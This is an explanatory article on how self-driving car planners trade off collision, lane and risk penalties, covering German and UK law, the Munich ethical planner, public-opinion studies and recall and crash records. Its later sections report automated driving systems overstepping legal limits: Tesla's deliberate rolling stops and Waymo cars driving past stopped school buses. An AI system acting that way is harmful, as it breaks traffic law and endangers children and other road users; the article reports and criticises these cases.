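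A stopped car can become an obstacle for everyone behind it. Once stopped, a car without a steering wheel and pedals may leave the minimal-risk state only when its technical supervisor, a person outside the car, tells it to. The rules also require someone to remove the stopped car from the road immediately. In its 2026 position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, Germany's digital industry association Bitkom asks for that requirement to be interpreted in a workable way, in line with the rules for ordinary vehicles.

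The duty to stop concerns whether the car may continue its journey, while a separate ordinance, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), covers imminent collisions. It requires the car to avoid hitting other people on or near the road if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither them nor its passengers. This resembles the American principles, and it explicitly protects the people in the car too. The collision clause does not specify whether the swerve may cross a solid line.

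In the verge example, the ordinance favours swerving if the obstacle is a person and a 1 per cent chance of a crash does not count as endangering anyone. If it does count, the car can only brake. The designer again has to decide what level of risk counts. The ordinance also requires the car to weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected and to choose its manoeuvre accordingly. That comes closer to requiring weights than anything in the American material, but the designer has to supply them, apart from the priority that German law gives to human life.

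Some of the ordinance's numbers can go straight into a planner:

- When giving way, the car must stay more than three seconds from a collision with whoever has priority. At 50 kilometres an hour, that is about 42 metres. A manufacturer that departs from this figure has to justify and document its choice.
- When predicting what other vehicles will do, the car assumes that they can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. A vehicle ahead at 50 kilometres an hour could then stop in just under 10 metres.

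Germany amended the ordinance in May 2026. The Bundestag transport committee's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (2026) proposed changes only to the section on test permits. Under that section, the Federal Motor Transport Authority may exempt test cars from section 1e, so a prototype on a German road may not have to stop when it has no lawful options left.

### Standards for the whole car

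Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That standard applies to a car's whole record, so a car could meet it even if it handled a particular swerve badly.

A designer could still use the standard to set the collision penalty. If careful and competent drivers crash once every d kilometres, a penalty equal to the reward for d kilometres of progress makes the indifference point match their record. The Act does not specify d. The American average of 829,000 kilometres includes drunk and careless drivers, so the figure for careful ones should be higher. The same method would give a penalty for leaving the road if anyone knew how often such drivers do so. But the two penalties would not determine when a particular swerve is lawful.

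United Nations Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, as adopted in 2020, allowed an evasive manoeuvre in an emergency but did not let the car cross its lane marking. This made lane keeping a hard constraint, so a car in the verge example would brake and stay in its lane, however likely it was to hit the obstacle.

Designers can learn less from enforcement than one might expect. For years, police in San Francisco could not ticket a car that had no driver. The law professor Cassandra Burke Robertson told *The Guardian* that the law had yet to catch up, in a comment quoted in The Daily's *Why are self-driving cars exempt from traffic tickets in San Francisco?* A 2024 California statute allows police, from July 2026, to send the manufacturer a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule.

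A company that receives such a notice for a crossed line would have to show what else the car could have done if it wanted to argue that the crossing was necessary, and ordinary driving records may not contain that. According to the Library of Congress's list, the data that German law requires keepers to store include the car's position, speed and acceleration and the safety systems it activated, but not the manoeuvres that the planner considered and rejected.

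## Whose risk should count, and for how much?

German and American rules on evasive manoeuvres protect the people around the car, but an objective with a single collision penalty, Wc, penalises hitting a post, a cyclist or a lorry equally. A designer who wants to treat them differently has to decide whose injuries count and for how much.

Suppose the obstacle in the verge example is a fallen tree, and a pedestrian is walking along the grass. If the car brakes, only its passenger can be hurt. If it swerves, the 1 per cent chance of a collision is a chance of hitting the pedestrian. Harm runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst possible, and risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The harm figures are illustrative:

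| | Brake in the lane | Swerve onto the verge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 20% | 1% |
| Harm if it happens | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.010 | 0 |
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0 | 0.008 |

Including severity in the collision penalty removes nearly all of the advantage of leaving the road. With a flat collision penalty of 100, the car swerves whenever the road penalty Wo is below 19. If the penalty is instead 100 times the harm, the expected penalty is 1.0 for braking and 0.8 plus Wo for swerving, so the car swerves only if Wo is below 0.2.

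The total risk is still a fifth lower on the verge, but all of it now falls on someone outside the car. Wc and Wo do not determine whether that is acceptable, because neither depends on who gets hurt.

### A quarter of a metre

Cars also move risk from one person to another when there is no emergency. Take a car passing between a cyclist on its right and a lorry on its left, with a metre to spare on each side. Suppose the chance of touching either is 1 in 10,000 at that distance and falls tenfold with every extra half metre. Contact would do a harm of 0.5 to the cyclist or 0.1 to the car's passenger, and almost none to the lorry driver. These are the risks per million passes:

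| Position of the car | Cyclist | Passenger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm nearer the cyclist | 158 | 3 | 161 |
| midway | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 25 cm nearer the lorry | 16 | 32 | 47 |

A collision term that treats hitting the cyclist and hitting the lorry as equally bad keeps the car midway between them, where the cyclist's risk is five times the passenger's. A planner that protected only its passenger would move towards the cyclist. The combined risk to cyclist and passenger is lowest about 17 centimetres from midway towards the lorry, where the two risks also happen to be equal. If midway is also the lane centre, a road term that penalises distance from the centre discourages this shift, so the road weight affects the cyclist's risk.

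*Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from IEAI, an AI ethics institute in Munich, points out that everyday choices, such as how much distance to keep, already determine who bears more risk. Much of the older debate was about trolley problems, in which every option is certain to kill somebody and the only choice is whom. Noah Goodall argued for a move to risk management in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), as did Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in a 2019 paper on trolleys and bull bars. A bull bar is a metal frame that protects the front of a vehicle and makes its collisions with pedestrians worse. People who fit bull bars don't choose a victim, but across thousands of vehicles the bars shift injuries from one group to another.

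*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) hypothesizes that lowering the car's own risk may raise the risk to others. It proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all the road users in a scene.

### A planner that adds up principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes the most fully worked-out example, a cost-based planner from the Technical University of Munich. The planner estimates the risk each candidate path poses to every road user, then sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner compares costs only within the highest level that contains any paths. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the risk limit, the car stays behind, however much time passing would save.

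The harm estimate starts from how much a collision would change each party's speed, which depends on the two masses. If a 1,600-kilogram car hits a standing 80-kilogram pedestrian at 10 metres per second, the pedestrian's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by 0.5. Formulas fitted to American crash data, one for people in vehicles and one for people outside them, convert this change into the probability of a serious injury or worse. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death against a lifelong disability. But because the estimate treats all injuries that are serious or worse the same, it also does not distinguish a broken thigh bone from a death.

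The cost of a valid path is the sum of its costs for risk, comfort and mobility. When no valid path exists, only the risk cost remains:

risk cost = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | least total risk | average risk across all road users |
| J_E | equal treatment | average difference in risk between pairs of road users |
| J_M | protecting the worst-off | the greatest harm anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ of at least 1 |
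| J_R | responsibility | each person's risk times their share of responsibility for it, added up |

The formula has no road term, so any rule against leaving the road has to come from the sorting of paths into levels.

With all weights at 1, γ at 1 and nobody responsible, the pedestrian example gives these risk costs:

- braking: 0.005 + 0.010 + 0.050 = 0.065
- swerving: 0.004 + 0.008 + 0.800 = 0.812

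The car brakes, even though swerving has the lower total risk and the smaller difference in risk. J_M makes up over 98 per cent of the cost function's value for swerving because it leaves out probability, and it would be just as large if the chance of hitting the pedestrian were one in a million. Because harm is below 1, raising γ shrinks J_M, and the car swerves once γ exceeds about 26. γ therefore acts as another weight, and equal weights do not give the principles equal influence.

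Because J_B and J_E average over the detected road users, the same danger to one pedestrian adds only a tenth as much to them when the car detects 20 road users instead of two, while the terms for comfort and mobility stay the same.

The planner gives less weight to a person's risk if that person is responsible for the danger. It works out the area that each road user could reach while obeying traffic rules, and counts a person as responsible if they would be hit outside that area. Motorised road users also bear a small share of responsibility based on their mass, however they behave. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that accounting for responsibility will discourage pedestrians from relying on the car to stop when they step into the road.

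They say that using w_B for both J_B and J_R ensures that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk for no benefit. The published formulas do not guarantee this, because J_B is an average and J_R is a plain sum. With two road users, each person's risk enters J_B at half its value. If a pedestrian's responsibility is 0.6, J_B and J_R together multiply her risk by −0.1, so the cost falls as her risk rises. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix this.

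### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a "standard" one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in America, Europe and China. Some scenarios were recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The other road users did not react to the car, so the team left out responsibility, and the tests could not have shown the problem with J_R.

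Most risks were close to zero, so the team looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner kept the car's risk about the same or slightly higher and greatly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the car's rose, but it was still higher than the car's because a collision harms them more.

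The simulated crashes gave weaker support, because the ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues put this down to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The main result also concerns quantities that the ethical planner is built to minimise, calculated with its own harm model, so it is better evidence that the planner works as designed than that it would prevent injuries. The university announced that it would next test the software on the road with its research vehicle, EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

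The equal weights in these tests are only an example. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a consensus among all road users, and propose surveying people's preferences as the next step. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might choose differently. Individual choice is hard to reconcile with such a consensus, because a passenger who turned up the weight on their own safety would also be choosing for the cyclist.

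### What German law lets a programmer weigh

Germany has gone further than most countries in setting official limits. The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) set out 20 rules for the transport ministry. Under rule 7, a car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. The Commission recognized that this could go wrong, for example if a damaged tanker spilled its oil, but preferred a simple rule that works in most cases.

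Rule 9 forbids any distinction based on personal features and any offsetting of victims against one another. Under the rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", and people who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people.

In explaining rule 9, the Commission compared such programming to vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be harmed, a measure that reduces everybody's risk equally is in everybody's interest, even that of the few it later harms. But the Commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It could not agree on what the car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can affect only how many of them survive.

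The Road Traffic Act adopted part of this. Under section 1e, as worded in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a driverless car needs an accident-avoidance system that does three things:

- It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance, with human life as the highest priority.
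- If endangering one human life or another is unavoidable, it applies no further weighting by personal characteristics.

Kirchmair (2023) says in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the bill became law almost unchanged. He translates the last point as a rule about harm to human life, but the German word, *Gefährdung*, means endangerment. The difference is important because a planner works with probabilities and can seldom predict with certainty that anyone will be harmed.

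Kirchmair also points out that the Act left out the ban on offsetting victims and did not require the car to save the greater number. The 2022 ordinance added one further rule after a Mercedes representative said the company's cars would put their occupants first. When protecting the occupants' lives would endanger other people, the car must not rank those people's protection below the occupants'.

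| What a programmer might weigh | Position in the German texts |
|---|---|
| chance of a collision, speed, mass | no restriction |
| a person against property or an animal | the person comes first |
| age, sex, physical or mental constitution | forbidden |
| number of people at risk | the Act does not say; the Commission allows general programming to reduce injuries |
| passengers against people outside | people outside must not rank lower |
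| pedestrians and cyclists against people in vehicles | the Commission wants as little risk as possible for vulnerable road users |

The ban on personal characteristics makes the harm estimate less accurate. An older pedestrian is more likely to die than a younger one in the same impact, so a model that ignores age underestimates the older person's risk. But a model that included age would steer the car towards younger people. Similarly, a planner that counted a cyclist's helmet as reducing harm would pass closer to cyclists who wear one. The law's examples do not mention helmets.

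The rules do not settle the pedestrian example either. Swerving has the lower total weighted risk if both people's risks count equally, but braking does if the pedestrian's risk counts more than 1.25 times as much as the passenger's. Neither weighting ranks people outside the car below its occupants. The swerve is clearly unlawful only if a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone counts as endangering them.

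### Two million opinions

The largest study of what the public wants is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018). Its website showed visitors a car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups the car should spare. The groups differed in size and in who was in them, for instance children or elderly people, doctors or homeless people. More than two million people made about 40 million choices. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

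These results are a poor basis for weights. German law forbids the preference for the young. The visitors were volunteers, and they had no option to say that the car should treat both groups alike. In the scenarios, the car also knew things that a real car would not, such as who is a doctor and who is certain to die. A preference for saving five people over one does not show whether a passenger's 20 per cent chance of a minor injury outweighs a pedestrian's 1 per cent chance of a grave one.

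Kirchmair adds that philosophers invented trolley problems for a different purpose. Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson took people's judgements about the cases as given and tried to explain them. Thomson was puzzled that most people would divert a trolley to save five people even though it would kill one, but would not push a man off a bridge to save five. If a small change in the story reverses the answer, a survey answer about one story is not a safe basis for a rule about others. Kirchmair still thinks it would be wrong to ignore a clear tendency in such surveys, partly because cars need public acceptance.

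Later experiments included probabilities. Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019), in *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, asked people whether a car should stay in its lane or swerve when either could lead to a collision. Participants tended to see staying in the lane and braking as a reasonable default, even when it did not minimise the expected loss. A designer could represent that preference with a penalty for leaving the road that applies even when the verge is harmless. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked a representative sample of Germans how a car should drive in everyday situations. Respondents did not want the car only to minimise collisions, and they were willing to accept some risk themselves for the benefit of others.

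These studies come closer to what a designer needs, but accepting risk in a survey is easier than buying a car that imposes it on its buyer. Geisslinger and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the harm to others.

### Three answers about the pedestrian

A utilitarian would have the car swerve because that minimizes total harm. The best argument for this is the Commission's comparison with vaccination. Someone who is equally likely to be the passenger or the pedestrian faces an average risk of 0.005 if cars brake and 0.004 if they swerve, so that person should want cars to swerve.

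But people do not divide their time equally between the two roles. On these figures, swerving benefits only those who are in the car in more than about 44 per cent of such encounters. Someone who walks everywhere bears more risk with no benefit, so the policy fails the Commission's condition that it reduce everyone's risk equally. The utilitarian can reply that this person gains from other manoeuvres, such as the shift towards the lorry. That may be true of a whole driving policy, but to find out, somebody would have to add up the risks for people who mostly walk.

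Egalitarians object that total risk can be low even when a few people bear a large share of it. Pedestrians and cyclists suffer the worst injuries and create little of the danger. An expert group advising the European Commission recommended redressing such inequalities in vulnerability, according to slides by one of its members, Mladenović (2021). *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study based on experts' views, found support both for treating all road users equally and for giving vulnerable ones special protection. These aims conflict when a car can protect a cyclist only by increasing its passenger's risk.

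Equality also has a weakness, because a planner can achieve it by making someone worse off. Suppose one path gives two people a risk of 0.002 each, and another gives them 0.002 and 0.001. If the worst possible harm is the same on both paths, the Munich formula with equal weights gives the first path a cost 0.0005 lower. A planner using it would therefore choose the first path, doubling one person's risk without lowering anyone else's.

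Giving priority to the worst-off avoids this, but the designer has to define "worst-off". If they are the people who could suffer the greatest harm, as in J_M, the car brakes to protect the pedestrian. If they are the people with the highest risk, the passenger's risk of 0.010 exceeds the pedestrian's 0.008, so the car swerves. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) summarises a planner that instead ranks the road users and reduces their risks in that order. With pedestrians ranked first, the car would brake.

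On a duty-based view, the car should brake even if swerving would lower the total risk, because it matters how each person comes to be at risk. The passenger chose to travel by car and benefits from the journey. The pedestrian did neither, and swerving would impose on her a danger that was not hers. The Commission's rule about people who are not involved expresses the same idea.

A duty never to put an uninvolved person at risk, though, would forbid driving past anyone on a pavement if taken literally. The duty therefore needs a limit on the risk a car may impose, much like the maximum acceptable risk in the Munich planner. The car would have to brake if the limit were a 0.5 per cent chance of hitting the pedestrian, but the duty would not rule out the swerve if the limit were 2 per cent.

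## What has gone wrong on public roads?

Companies that run self-driving cars rarely publish the cars' objectives, so outsiders have to rely mostly on official documents about failures to learn how a robotaxi weighs hitting a kerb against hitting a pedestrian. In America, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle describes the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates selected crashes.

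These documents describe what the car did, and sometimes which part of its software failed, but they do not include the formula. A car may hit something because its objective gave the collision too low a penalty. The cause may also lie outside the objective, if the car failed to detect the object, relied on a faulty map or wrongly predicted what someone else would do.

### A utility pole in Phoenix

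On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving through an alley to collect a passenger. The alley had wooden utility poles on both sides. *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* (Wessling, 2024) reports that the poles stood level with the road, not on a kerb, and that yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. The car pulled over and hit a pole at 8 miles per hour. The crash damaged the car but injured nobody.

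Waymo recalled 672 vehicles, which ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates* gives as its entire fleet. In the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo states that a car could hit a pole or similar permanent object if all of these were true:

- The object stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
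- The perception system had given the object a low damage score.
- The object was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the object would have made the car keep away.

Waymo does not define the damage score. Judging by its name, the score probably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the planner can decide how strongly to avoid it. Without such an estimate, a car would brake as hard for a plastic bag as for a concrete block.

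On that reading, the road term and the collision term both failed at the same spot. Suppose the collision penalty is 100 times the damage score, crossing a hard road edge costs 30 points, and giving up the chosen stopping place costs 2. These figures are illustrative, and the table shows the penalty for driving into the pole:

| | No hard edge on the map | Hard edge on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Damage score 0.01 | 1 (the car hits the pole) | 31 (it stops elsewhere) |
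| Damage score 0.5 | 50 (it stops elsewhere) | 80 (it stops elsewhere) |

Either a hard edge or a realistic damage score alone would have prevented the crash, as would a rubbish bin beside the pole if the car had reacted to the bin. It was probably rare in normal driving for all three to be missing. Safe Autonomy's blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) guesses that the car could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble and that pulling over exposed the fault.

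The post also argues that the map was correct, since the whole surface of the alley except the poles was drivable, and that changing the map was only a workaround. Waymo called the problem a mapping and software issue. The filing gives some support to Waymo's description, because it says the updates were meant to make the map meet Waymo's own specifications near poles.

The post attributes the low damage score to a setting that marked every utility pole as acceptable to hit, though it labels part of this explanation as speculation. If every utility pole had a low score, it would be odd for Waymo to list the score as a separate condition. Perhaps the perception system misjudged only some poles. In that case, the collision term may have been sound but received the wrong damage score.

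By 3 June, Waymo had updated the software in every car to improve its response to poles. By 6 June, every car was using a map that included the hard edges that had been missing. The filing does not mention a change to the damage scores, but Wessling reports that, according to Waymo, the update corrects that error. With the new map, the road term protects the car even if it misjudges a pole. This protection covers only mapped poles, so the car still depends on the software to avoid a pole put up last week.

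Some later Waymo filings identify the fault more clearly than others. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers by cars running software in use until November 2024. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the car detected the object or how it responded, so it is unclear whether perception or planning failed.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a recall that followed an incident on 20 April 2026. An empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. Waymo says that its cars may slow without stopping for a flooded lane on faster roads. It left the cause blank in the filing, but the planner may have treated stopping in fast traffic as a danger in itself. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it kept the 3,791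 recalled vehicles away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

### One second in Tempe

The records are much fuller for an older and far worse crash. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. In NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

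| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | detected her and classed her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | classed her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | classed her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | classed her as a bicycle in its path; suppressed braking for one second |
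| 0.2 | 41 mph | sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | switched off when the operator took the wheel |

Perception and prediction used up most of the available time. Whenever the system changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. No collision weight would have helped in those seconds, because the system had not predicted a collision for the planner to avoid.

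In the last 1.2 seconds, the system behaved as Uber had designed it to. Uber defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily.

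After that second, the system braked as hard as it was permitted to, but only if this would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded the alert and slowed gradually. Under this rule, as under a fixed collision penalty, hitting someone at 20 miles per hour is treated as no better than hitting them at 39.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact instead of delaying, under the limits then in force, it would still have hit her at a little over 30 miles per hour, because the braking took more than a second to build up. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit on the build-up to 20 metres per second cubed. With both changes, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 22 miles per hour.

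Better perception would have made a larger difference. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the woman as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and predicted that she would cross. In the simulation, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also turned off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

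### Needless braking and missed hazards

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because every car that brakes for hazards will sometimes brake for nothing. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, M the penalty for failing to brake for a real hazard, and F the penalty for braking hard when nothing is there. Braking has the lower expected penalty when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If M, the penalty for missing a real hazard, is 1,000 times F, the penalty for braking needlessly, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about one in 1,000. Suppose one alarm in 50 is real. For each real hazard, braking at every alarm causes 49 needless stops, a penalty of 49F, while ignoring every alarm incurs a penalty of 1,000F. If the designer sets F too high, the car will ride smoothly but brake too late.

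Waiting for more information can reduce both kinds of error, but only when the car has room to wait. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers 20 metres in a second. Uber's delay applied only once gentle braking was no longer enough, when the car had the least room to wait.

Evidence about needless braking comes from Tesla's driver-assistance systems. NHTSA opened an investigation covering 695,000 cars in February 2022, after drivers complained that their cars slowed suddenly with nothing ahead. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), NHTSA's closing summary, reports that a car typically lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds on a fast road, often in sunshine with shadows on the surface. It lists 1,182 incidents reported to NHTSA and 25,731 reported to Tesla, but no collisions. Tesla released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, and reports had fallen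 to 19 a year by 2025. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because the hazard was low, but it did not rule out a defect.

This suggests that F is small for a mild slowdown. But the drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator, which nobody can do in an empty robotaxi. The slowdowns were also gentler than an emergency stop. Losing 15 miles per hour in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, half of Uber's limit. An emergency stop would give a driver behind much less time to react.

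Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 9 metres from that speed and about 29 metres from 45 miles per hour. The faster car has to decide whether to brake while the object is much further away and harder to identify, so the low-speed tests provide little evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

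### Rolling through stop signs

Tesla's rolling stop involved no error of perception and no loophole discovered by a policy in training. Its engineers added the behaviour on purpose in October 2020, to a test version of the driver-assistance software that the company calls Full Self-Driving (FSD). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla explains that a car could pass through an all-way stop at between 0.1 and 5.6 miles per hour without first coming to a complete stop. It did so only if:

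- the feature was enabled in the software's profile settings
- the junction was an all-way stop
- the car was already below 5.6 miles per hour
- it detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less

If any condition failed, the car made a full stop, so stopping was in effect a hard constraint with a written exception. A legislature can create such an exception, but Tesla created this one itself. Green Car Reports' *Tesla vehicles recalled for rolling past stop signs* says that rolling stops violate most state laws.

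After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to disable the rolling-stop feature in 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature, but this is weak evidence of safety because the filing does not include the number of rolling stops the cars had made. The case against the feature was therefore based on the law and a possible risk rather than a record of harm.

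### Stopped school buses

Waymo's conduct around school buses is the clearest officially documented case of one driving goal overriding another. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December.

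In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that its cars stopped or began to stop for a school bus, then set off again while the bus's signals were still active. The company had designed the cars not to impede priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was yielding, its software sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

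That feature was not new, but the cars began to behave this way only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. Such a change can expose a bad weight. Suppose passing the bus carries a penalty of 10 and blocking a priority vehicle a penalty of 15. If the software estimates a 10 per cent chance that the car is blocking the bus, waiting has an expected penalty of 1.5, so the car waits. If new software estimates an 80 per cent chance, waiting has an expected penalty of 12, so the car drives past the bus. The weights are the same in both cases, and tests with the old software would not have revealed the problem.

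Waymo describes the remedy as a change of priority, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer takes precedence over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. It does not say whether its planner uses weights, a ranking or separate rules. Waymo installed the update between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The update did not end the violations. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that by 1 December, Austin's school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, the latest of them after the update. At least eight of the 20 were therefore not among the 12 that Waymo had linked to this fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 incidents by late January.

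One of the later incidents involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If the car accepted that answer, giving bus signals a higher priority would not have prevented this. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the stop.

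In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo finished the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. Both accounts could be true, since the incidents may have clustered in the winter and not every violation leads to a citation.

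### Red lights and oncoming lanes

The largest official inquiry into cars leaving their own lane concerns Tesla's FSD. NHTSA opened it in October 2025 with 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of the reports, a car ran a red light at a junction and then crashed. NHTSA said at the time that in some of the incidents, the car appeared to have moved into an oncoming lane with little notice to the driver.

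Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the inquiry covers 2.9 million vehicles and that complaints had risen to 62 by December. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to take over. Regulators say many drivers in accidents reported getting no warning. Even with clear instructions, a driver who gets no warning is a poor safeguard against an unexpected swerve.

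None of these reports shows that Tesla set the penalty for crossing a lane line too low. A car might enter the oncoming lane because it misread the markings, or because it read them correctly and its planner still selected that path. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that the agency would assess both whether FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings accurately and whether it responds to them appropriately. A separate investigation of FSD in sun glare, fog and dust is more clearly about perception. NHTSA has upgraded it to an engineering analysis, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

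### Single failures and crash rates

When CBS News asked about the school buses, Waymo cited its overall record, claiming five times fewer injury crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures as 80 per cent fewer crashes causing injury and 91 per cent fewer causing serious injury. These are Waymo's own comparisons, but if they are even roughly right, a handful of recalls does not show that its cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

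A low injury rate also doesn't show that a car's priorities are right. The pole crash and the school-bus incidents in Waymo's recall injured nobody, so a count of injury crashes would leave them out. A car could pass stopped school buses for months and keep an excellent injury record until it hit a child who stepped out.

Judging Waymo's record around school buses requires comparing how often its cars and human drivers pass them illegally. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, has said the company is confident its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). He has also said that they safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 2,000 a week, the 12 citations in about seven weeks would be roughly one per 1,200 encounters. But many of those encounters may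 have been with moving buses, and some violations probably went unrecorded. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally, but the filing does not give the rate.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She suffered minor injuries. In a statement quoted by Blad, Waymo says that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. It adds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

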